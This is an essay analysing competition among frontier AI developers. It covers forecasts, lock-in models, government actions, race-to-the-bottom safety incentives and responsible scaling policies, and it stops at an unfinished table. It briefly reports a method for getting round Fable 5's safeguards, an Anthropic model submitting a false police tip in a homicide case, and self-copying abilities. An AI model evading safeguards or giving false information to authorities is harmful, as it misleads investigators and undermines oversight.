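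Agents already generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo Ventures, yet spending there still shifted to OpenAI in September. But people who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Most companies still supervise their agents closely. Kharazian finds that Sundays accounted for only 6.3% of businesses' token use in the third quarter of 2026, about the same share as for ordinary card payments, which suggests that employees start most of the work. Agents will probably make switching easier in programming, where tests can check a new model's work, and harder where a company relies on an agent's memory and has no good way to test a replacement.

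### The data that would settle it

The best evidence would be data that track individual customers over several years. Researchers could take every company that bought from Anthropic in 2025 and record, through 2028, which developers it used and how much it spent with each. Suppose a company spent $1 million in 2025, all with Anthropic, and in 2028 spends $3 million with Anthropic and $6 million with OpenAI. Anthropic has kept the customer and tripled its sales to it, but its share of the company's spending has fallen from 100% to a third.

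The most useful periods to study would be those when a rival had a better or cheaper model for several months. If customers stayed anyway, that would show that something besides quality was holding them. Ramp could track payments by the companies it serves, but cloud companies would have to supply the figures for many of the largest buyers. For consumers, researchers would need to link each cancellation to any new subscription elsewhere, including subscriptions bought through app stores.

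## How past forecasts fared and why prediction is hard

People have been forecasting the market for frontier models since at least 2023, so their early forecasts can now be checked. Three of the best-known from that year, by a pair of economists, a Google engineer and Anthropic, each correctly predicted part of what followed.

### Three forecasts from 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI was the clear market leader, and Vipra and Korinek expected a strong tendency toward concentration among the most capable models. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra described "fierce competition" instead. More than a dozen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and the best models were hard to tell apart. The two economists used a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its chance of winning a comparison is

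p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked fourth, by 54 points. At that gap, people would prefer OpenAI's answer only 58% of the time.

The economists had changed their description of the market more than their theory, since they still thought high fixed costs might concentrate the market later. The 2023 forecast is hard to score because it gave no date and allowed for either one leading developer or a few. It was right about intense competition behind the frontier, but neither version gave any reason to expect Anthropic to have the most revenue by mid-2026.

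The Google memo made bolder predictions. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* but said they disagreed with it. Sernau was impressed by what volunteers had done with Meta's leaked Llama model in a few weeks. One group had spent $100 training a chatbot called Koala, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" and predicted that open models would eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its approach, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

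Open models did stay close to the frontier, and by October 2026 they accounted for about 70% of paid tokens on OpenRouter. But customers there still spent most of their money on closed models, and OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion a quarter. Meta did not win either. The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025) had predicted that Meta would start charging for Llama in 2025. It marked that forecast wrong, noting that Llama 4 had disappointed and Chinese developers had released better open models.

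Anthropic's forecast was part of a pitch to investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) quotes the company's belief that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The forecast can't be fully tested until the models of 2027 and 2028 are out, but so far no single company has pulled away. Google and OpenAI kept replacing each other at the top of Epoch AI's index in the winter of 2025–26, and Moonshot's open model passed Claude Fable 5 within about five months. The forecast looks more accurate if it refers to a group of companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all among the leading developers in 2023 and still are.

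In the same pitch, Anthropic greatly underestimated the cost of competing. It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and expected its next frontier model to cost $1 billion, but by mid-2026 it had raised $141 billion.

### Forecasts with scores

Famous predictions are often too vague to score, but some surveys collect numerical forecasts that are checked later. In late 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. The table shows some results from Epoch AI's review of the survey.

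| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

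The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, although some forecasters had the advantage of responding to the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure. The forecasters were also unusually optimistic about AI progress, with half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

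Part of the error came from old data. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than the median forecast implied.

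Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but predicted only $17 billion of revenue. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra then forecast $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60% chance of between $60 billion and $300 billion. The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI already total about $130 billion without xAI, so the central forecast was probably a little low, but the range includes the current total.

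A smaller group of 13 people on the forecasting site Metaculus came much closer. Their estimate for the same total was $29.9 billion, within 2% of the result (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues*, 2024). But the question stayed open until the end of 2025, so they may have settled on that figure after most of the year's growth had happened. Their accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well people can forecast three years ahead.

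There are fewer scored forecasts of which developer will lead. In January 2025, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave Google a 36% chance of having the top model at the end of the year, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%, according to *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). Google won, and its price reached 99.9%, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*. Google was the traders' favorite in January, but they still thought it more likely than not that another company would win.

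The result also depended on the choice of leaderboard. Polymarket used one based on people's preferences, but on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, OpenAI passed Google in December and stayed first until February. OpenAI also had about twice Anthropic's revenue, so a forecaster who had named OpenAI could reasonably have claimed to be right.

The annual State of AI Report has the longest record, and it grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In an analysis of the predictions through 2024, which counted a partly right prediction as half, those about what companies would do scored 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics each scored only 38%. The investment and geopolitics scores each rest on only four predictions, so one different result could move either score by 25 points.

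By its own account, the State of AI Report often got the timing wrong, or picked the right trend but the wrong company. For example, it correctly predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1, but it also expected Apple's research to speed up the spread of AI that runs on personal devices, which it counts as a miss. Someone trying to name the developers of 2029 could easily make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a newer panel whose forecasts of technology companies' valuations should eventually give a better test.

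### The total is easier to forecast than its parts

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue has grown quickly every year since 2023, but the split between them has changed greatly. The first row below uses figures from Epoch AI, the next two use figures from You and Bye, and the last adds the latest run rates for both companies.

| | Combined run-rate revenue | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6.4 billion | 14% |
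| End of 2025 | $30 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 62% |
| November 2026 | $131 billion | 62% |

Anthropic counts more of its cloud sales than OpenAI does, so its true share may be nearer 54%, but that hardly changes the trend. A forecaster at the end of 2024 who expected the total to triple every year would have predicted $58 billion for the end of 2026. That has the right direction but is less than half the latest figure, $131 billion. Even with the correct total, a forecaster who expected the companies to keep their shares would have predicted $18 billion for Anthropic, when it had $81 billion.

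The total is steadier because customers who switch between the two companies do not change it. Falling prices were also fairly predictable, since better chips and published research lower costs for every developer. The speed of the decline was harder to forecast than its direction, and estimates of how fast training costs fall still range from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

Knowing which company had the better offer did not help much in forecasting which would lead in revenue. In late 2025, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, OpenAI led the closed developers in capability, and GPT-5 cost a twelfth as much as Claude Opus for roughly comparable performance. Anthropic still passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue by the following summer.

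Profits are harder to forecast than revenue because they are a small difference between two large numbers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. If revenue had been 3.3% higher at the same cost, there would have been no loss. A forecaster would have had to predict both revenue and costs to within a few percent to tell whether Anthropic would make an operating profit.

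The number of surviving developers is similarly sensitive to small errors in growth rates. Even in the same fortnight, two careful observers can disagree about the market. Parekh called it a race between Anthropic and OpenAI after comparing their model scores, revenue, computing commitments and valuations. Pejic gave more weight to future access to money and to Google's chips, cloud and products, and so named Google instead of OpenAI. Parekh also used a run rate of about $70 billion for OpenAI, but within days press reports put it nearer $50 billion.

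### Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies

Better data would improve some of these forecasts, but in some markets even complete knowledge of customers would not be enough to predict the outcome. The economist Brian Arthur explained why in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but nobody knows their order of arrival. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because more people write software for it.

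Suppose the first group values A at 10 and B at 6, the second group values them the other way round, and each earlier adopter adds 1. A customer from the first group then compares

10 + n_A with 6 + n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Once B is five ahead, even customers who prefer A get more from B. Everyone who arrives later chooses B too, which Arthur calls lock-in.

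At the start, each technology has an even chance of taking the market. If technology A happens to get two customers ahead, its chance rises to 70%. The market locks in to one technology after 25 customers on average. Someone who knew every customer's preferences could therefore predict that one technology would win, and roughly how soon, but not which one.

If earlier adopters don't affect how attractive a technology is, customers keep following their own tastes. Each technology ends up with close to half of the market, because the effects of who happens to arrive first average out. If earlier adopters make a technology less attractive, for example by overloading it, the shares stay even closer to half.

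An urn containing one red ball and one blue ball illustrates the same difference. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until they have added 100 balls. Every number of added red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance that from 40 to 60 of them are red is 21 in 101, or about 21%. If they tossed a coin to choose each new ball's color instead, the chance would be 96%.

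Early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red has about a 75% chance of finishing ahead, but the hundredth ball changes red's share by less than one percentage point.

However, the feedback has to be strong enough. If you chose each new ball's color by drawing from the urn half the time and tossing a coin the other half, the share of red would drift back toward 50%. If each color's chance of being drawn were instead proportional to the square of its number of balls, almost all the balls would eventually be one color.

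### How predictable each view makes the market

The four views of the AI market disagree about how strong such feedback is, so they also disagree about what anyone can forecast.

The view that AI-run research will let a leading developer pull away involves the strongest feedback. If a slightly better model helps its developer make the next one better still, a few months' luck could decide the market. Forecasting the winner would be close to guesswork until one developer gained that early lead, and would become easy soon after.

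A few firms could dominate even without a feedback loop from user data. Such a loop would have that effect, but in Sutton's theory, rising research budgets can also limit the market to three firms, without favoring the current leader. Forecasters might then be able to predict how many firms there would be, even if they couldn't predict which ones.

If models become interchangeable, feedback is weak or even works against the leader, because followers can copy its advances at lower cost. Prices should then be easy to forecast, but market shares might not be, since customers who see no difference between two models could all switch to whichever is slightly cheaper.

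People who expect the owners of chips, clouds and distribution to share the market can make the most specific forecasts, because anyone can see who owns those assets today. But their view fits the cloud companies' earnings from AI better than it does the success of two start-ups against Google.

Under Arthur's model, OpenAI would probably have kept its early lead. It did not, so the advantage a developer gains from already having customers has apparently been weak so far. Another possibility is that coding agents started a new contest in which having many chatbot users helped little. In that case, each use of AI could lock in around one developer while the overall leader kept changing.

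Arthur's model also leaves out the fact that many businesses buy from several AI developers and can shift work between them every month, which makes lock-in less likely. In the model, customers choose only once and pick only one technology.

### Shocks from outside the market

Even without strong feedback, a forecast can fail because something changes outside the market, such as training methods. Parekh describes a measure OpenAI uses to track how well its models predict text. It barely moved between late 2023 and 2025, then improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed this improvement.

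Even a good forecast of that measure would not have shown which product would be most valuable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that new abilities appeared as the measure improved, but that nobody knew in advance when they would appear. When coding agents improved in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Anthropic gained more than OpenAI, whose revenue came mostly from consumers.

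Stock markets can also change what developers can afford. Pejic reports that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, 2026, partly because they joined a widely followed share index. Anthropic's models and customers hardly changed that week, but to raise $20 billion it would have had to sell 244 million shares at the lower price and only 182 million at the higher one.

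Governments can single out one developer. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

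In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on the company by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of its contract dispute with Anthropic, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

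A forecaster who had foreseen the label might still have misjudged its effect. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

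The second intervention was more sudden. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer.

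The government cited national security but gave Anthropic few details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this method used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The order had lasted 18 days, about a third of the usual eight weeks between leading releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it had lasted all summer, many customers would have had to choose between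 an older Claude model and a competitor's. Total spending on AI might have changed little, but OpenAI could have regained the lead in revenue.

Nobody could have been expected to predict the exact time of that order. But a forecaster can allow for surprises without knowing what they will be. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a major change in training methods, the same chance of a financial shock, and the same chance of a government act against a leading developer. If these are independent, the chance of at least one in three years is

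1 − 0.8^9 ≈ 87%

The 20% is only illustrative, but even modest risks add up over three years. If a forecast for the end of 2029 assumes no such shock, that assumption is therefore probably false.

### Whether hindsight exaggerates the difficulty

Any market can look unpredictable if you collect only its worst forecasts. People remember the Google memo because it was bold and much of it was wrong, while few people repeat dull predictions that came true. Surprises such as the June order also stand out more in hindsight than uneventful days.

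The scored surveys are less open to this objection because the organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. The same respondents predicted FrontierMath scores almost exactly but missed revenue by nearly half, so some things were harder for them to forecast. The Polymarket traders also recorded their doubts in advance, giving Google a 36% chance with their own money at stake.

This evidence is limited because the survey covered one year and asked only one question about the developers' finances, on their total revenue. Its participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so other people might have done better. Bad forecasts can also come from bad data, as with the outdated revenue figure. To show that AI is harder to forecast than other young industries, researchers would need to ask similar questions about those industries and score the answers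 the same way.

Hindsight can also make the past look more predictable than it was. Pejic calls OpenAI's focus on consumers a key mistake, which seems obvious after Anthropic's success with businesses, but even Anthropic did not foresee how well its strategy would work. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had told investors its run-rate revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028. The company passed that figure more than a year early.

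## How competition changes what developers do about safety

A developer that delays a model for more testing pays the whole cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a developer $2 billion in profit and lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage, the testing saves $5 billion on average and is worth doing. But if the developer would have to pay for only $100 billion of the damage, the testing saves it $1 billion on average, half of what the delay costs.

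The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Someone who appears in a fake intimate image, for example, may never have dealt with the company whose model produced it.

This problem would exist even with a single developer, but competition makes it worse by making delay more expensive. If a rival released an equally good model during those two months, the developer would also lose customers, and the delay might cost $4 billion instead of $2 billion.

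### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

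A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points, which adds 0.0067 to its expected payoff. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same.

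As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and the cuts stop once the gain equals the cost. In this equilibrium neither team can do better by changing its own choice. When μ is less than en, each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

and otherwise each chooses complete safety. Here s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Each team still wins half the time, but its average payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

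With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 because each team wins only a fifth of the time, and its own recklessness can hurt it only when it wins. The next table shows the chance of disaster for the same μ and e when teams know more about each other.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

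This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions, because caution would almost certainly lose it the race. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without falling behind. A leader that is 0.2 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.2, because a rival that took no precautions could then only draw level.

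More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win while being careful. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

Today's closed developers are only weeks apart and anyone can look up their benchmark scores, which most resembles the last row of the table.

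### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, one team wins the only prize, but OpenAI earned $10 billion in a quarter while it was behind Anthropic in revenue. If coming second pays well, e is well below 1. In the two-team example without information, halving e to 0.5 brings both teams back to complete safety. The race model is therefore most worrying if AI-run research lets one developer get permanently ahead, since coming second would then be worth much less.

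The model also has no customers or regulators, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A real developer might survive an accident that ruined other people, which would make it less careful than the model predicts.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development. Each advance raises a firm's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3%. If the risk of disaster that month is 1%, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

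Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both took roughly that position in January 2026. Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but said such a pause would be hard to enforce.

In this model, better information usually helps. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms are slow to find out, both may race until there is a disaster. The drawback of fast detection is that each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

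The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they study different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rivals have stopped. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore make a race more dangerous even if inspecting large training runs would make it safer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, players race if the winner's advantage is large enough, however big the shared catastrophe would be. Nobody yet knows how large the advantage of being first in AI is, so the danger of the race cannot be determined from theory.

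### What rewards care

Business customers have reason to pay for reliability. A bank that lets an agent move money will lose some of it if the agent makes mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models developers whose customers compete with one another. In an earlier model with one developer and one customer, weak safety rules could backfire, but not in the newer one. Conclusions about regulation can therefore depend on how a model represents customers.

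However, customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A software company has little reason to pay extra so that a stranger can't use the same model to design a weapon. Some customers dislike caution. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two developers' pledges to slow down unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from them. Nolan notes that President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

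Liability makes a developer pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what it owns. A developer worth $50 billion could not pay the $100 billion in the opening example. Insurance could help, because insurers can charge careless companies more. But Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

A developer with a bad reputation should also lose sales, though this is hard to observe in a growing market. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) mentions that, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. Anthropic's run-rate revenue still reached $81 billion in November. Some customers may have left or bought less, but total revenue doesn't separate those losses from growth elsewhere.

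Experienced researchers are scarce, so employees who care about safety can put pressure on a developer by threatening to leave, but they need to know what the developer is doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to showing complete versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see them. Employees can also report breaches anonymously, and the company is not allowed to use their contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

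Finally, one company's accident could lead to strict rules or lost trust for all developers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists this shared downside among five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate. But shared damage also weakens each developer's reason to be careful, since its rivals get part of the benefit from its precautions. This shared risk gives developers a stronger reason to want safety rules that bind everyone.

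### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

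Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause could encourage a race like the one in the 2013 model, because one developer's carelessness would allow another to be less careful. The conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability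 to do safety research.

The current version, in effect since July 8, still includes some promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
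| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table includes no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so. Developers of closed models are only weeks apart, so the most likely situation may be one that the promises don't cover.

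*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve its risk reports. The board and the trust that chooses most board members must also approve if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

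Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether such checks would survive a missed revenue target, and suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. For Anthropic, about $17 billion of computing bills would come due during that delay, though its older models would keep earning money. Outside shareholders could do little if the trust failed, because to enforce the trust agreement in court they would have to hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case.

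### What developers have done

Anthropic took the same position with investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had suggested a slowdown might benefit the world if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

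In September, days after Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The report shows that a competitor's launch can affect when Anthropic releases a model, but not that Anthropic planned to skip any tests.

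Anthropic also put off training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay was costly, since it lasted more than half the usual time between leading releases. But preventing theft also protects Anthropic's business, because a stolen model could become a competitor's product. A delay that mainly protected other people would be better evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for safety.

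In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain the change, but so could OpenAI's shift toward automated tests, which take less time.

Moonshot gave up some capability for safety in a fiercely competitive part of the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks. The precaution matters more for an open-weight model because Moonshot can't monitor people who run it on their own computers or withdraw the copies they have.

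Despite the precaution, the new model scored far above the previous model's 33%, so it was much more useful to attackers. Moonshot may also have lost few sales, since most customers do not buy a model for hacking. The company also had political reasons to look responsible, because policymakers in Washington had recently debated a ban on open models.

### Telling competition apart from other causes

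Developers change their safeguards for several reasons at once, and the history of Anthropic's policy shows two besides competition. In October 2024 the company stopped requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own, because it no longer thought those abilities dangerous enough. It also began testing models less often, saying that a three-month schedule had left too little time to improve the tests. Only the February 2026 change rested mainly on what competitors might do. These are Anthropic's own explanations, and a company under commercial pressure may find technical reasons for relaxing its rules more convincing than it otherwise would.

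Laws can counter competitive pressure to weaken safeguards. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. If its safeguards improve, the cause may be those laws rather than customer demand.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, which a developer would feel even without rivals; the risk that one developer's work imposes on others; and the contest between developers.

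Researchers could look for the effect of competition by comparing how long each developer tested its models before release. If competition shortens testing, the shortest tests should come just after a rival's launch, and the longest when a developer is clearly ahead. If automation is what shortens testing, tests should get shorter regardless of what rivals do.

In one case that fits the first pattern, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in the spring of 2026, when no public model matched it. Its lead may have allowed it to be careful, but it may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

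### One firm, a few rivals or many suppliers

| | One dominant firm | A few close rivals | Many cheap suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delaying a release | Lowest | Highest | High where customers switch easily |
| Money for safety research | Most | A lot, if margins stay high | Little |
| Customers' power to punish carelessness | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Ability to pay for damage | Greatest | Great | Often poor |
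| Number of developers to watch | One | A few | Many, plus users of downloaded models |

A dominant firm has the most time to test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competing firms always push the technology at least as far as one firm alone would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry split among more firms puts a larger share of its resources into speed. But a dominant firm weighs only its own losses, and its customers have no alternative if it becomes careless.

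When a few developers compete closely, customers can leave a careless one, but each developer also has the most to lose from a short delay. A small group has an advantage over a larger one because its members can watch each other and would notice fairly quickly if one stopped taking safety precautions.

The safer market structure also depends on the kind of accident. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure, independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure is 1% with one developer and 9.6% with ten. If a failure breaks the software of that developer's customers, the average damage is the same in both cases, because each of the ten developers has a tenth of the customers. Having ten developers also makes it much less likely that everyone's systems fail at once. But if a single failure could start a pandemic, having ten developers makes disaster almost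 ten times as likely.

Having many cheap suppliers also makes misuse harder to prevent. If nine of them refuse to help with cyberattacks, a criminal can use the tenth. Open models lag the leading model by several months, which gives software companies some time to fix the flaws the leading model can find before an open model can find them too. This only helps if the leading developer shares what its model finds and the companies fix the flaws before the open model comes out.

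## Competition policy: acting early or waiting

Governments can also try to influence how many developers there are, but they must decide when to act. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and it is expensive to change. Narechania and Sitaraman discuss this dilemma in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and add that an established industry has more political power to weaken or block new rules.

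The dilemma applies to market structure too. At the end of 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, a government worried about concentration would probably have written its rules with OpenAI in mind. Less than three years later, Anthropic had more revenue. Regulators now know much more about the industry, partly from Anthropic's prospectus. But developers have signed huge long-term contracts for computing, so changing how developers and cloud companies deal with each other would disrupt far more than in 2023.

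### The case for acting now

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. Models improve quickly, they argue, but the structure of the industry is fairly stable. Three companies dominate cloud computing, for example, and also compete with some of the developers that depend on them. Governments can therefore foresee many of the harms and write rules to prevent them.

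Antitrust lawsuits may not be enough to protect competition, because courts usually act after the damage and US law makes some cases hard to win. A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival breaks the law only if it is likely to recover its losses later. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell competing internet providers access to its network at a price that let them compete. A cloud company that charged rival developers high prices might defend itself in the same way.

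The two professors propose several tools that governments have used in other industries.

| Tool | Earlier example | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
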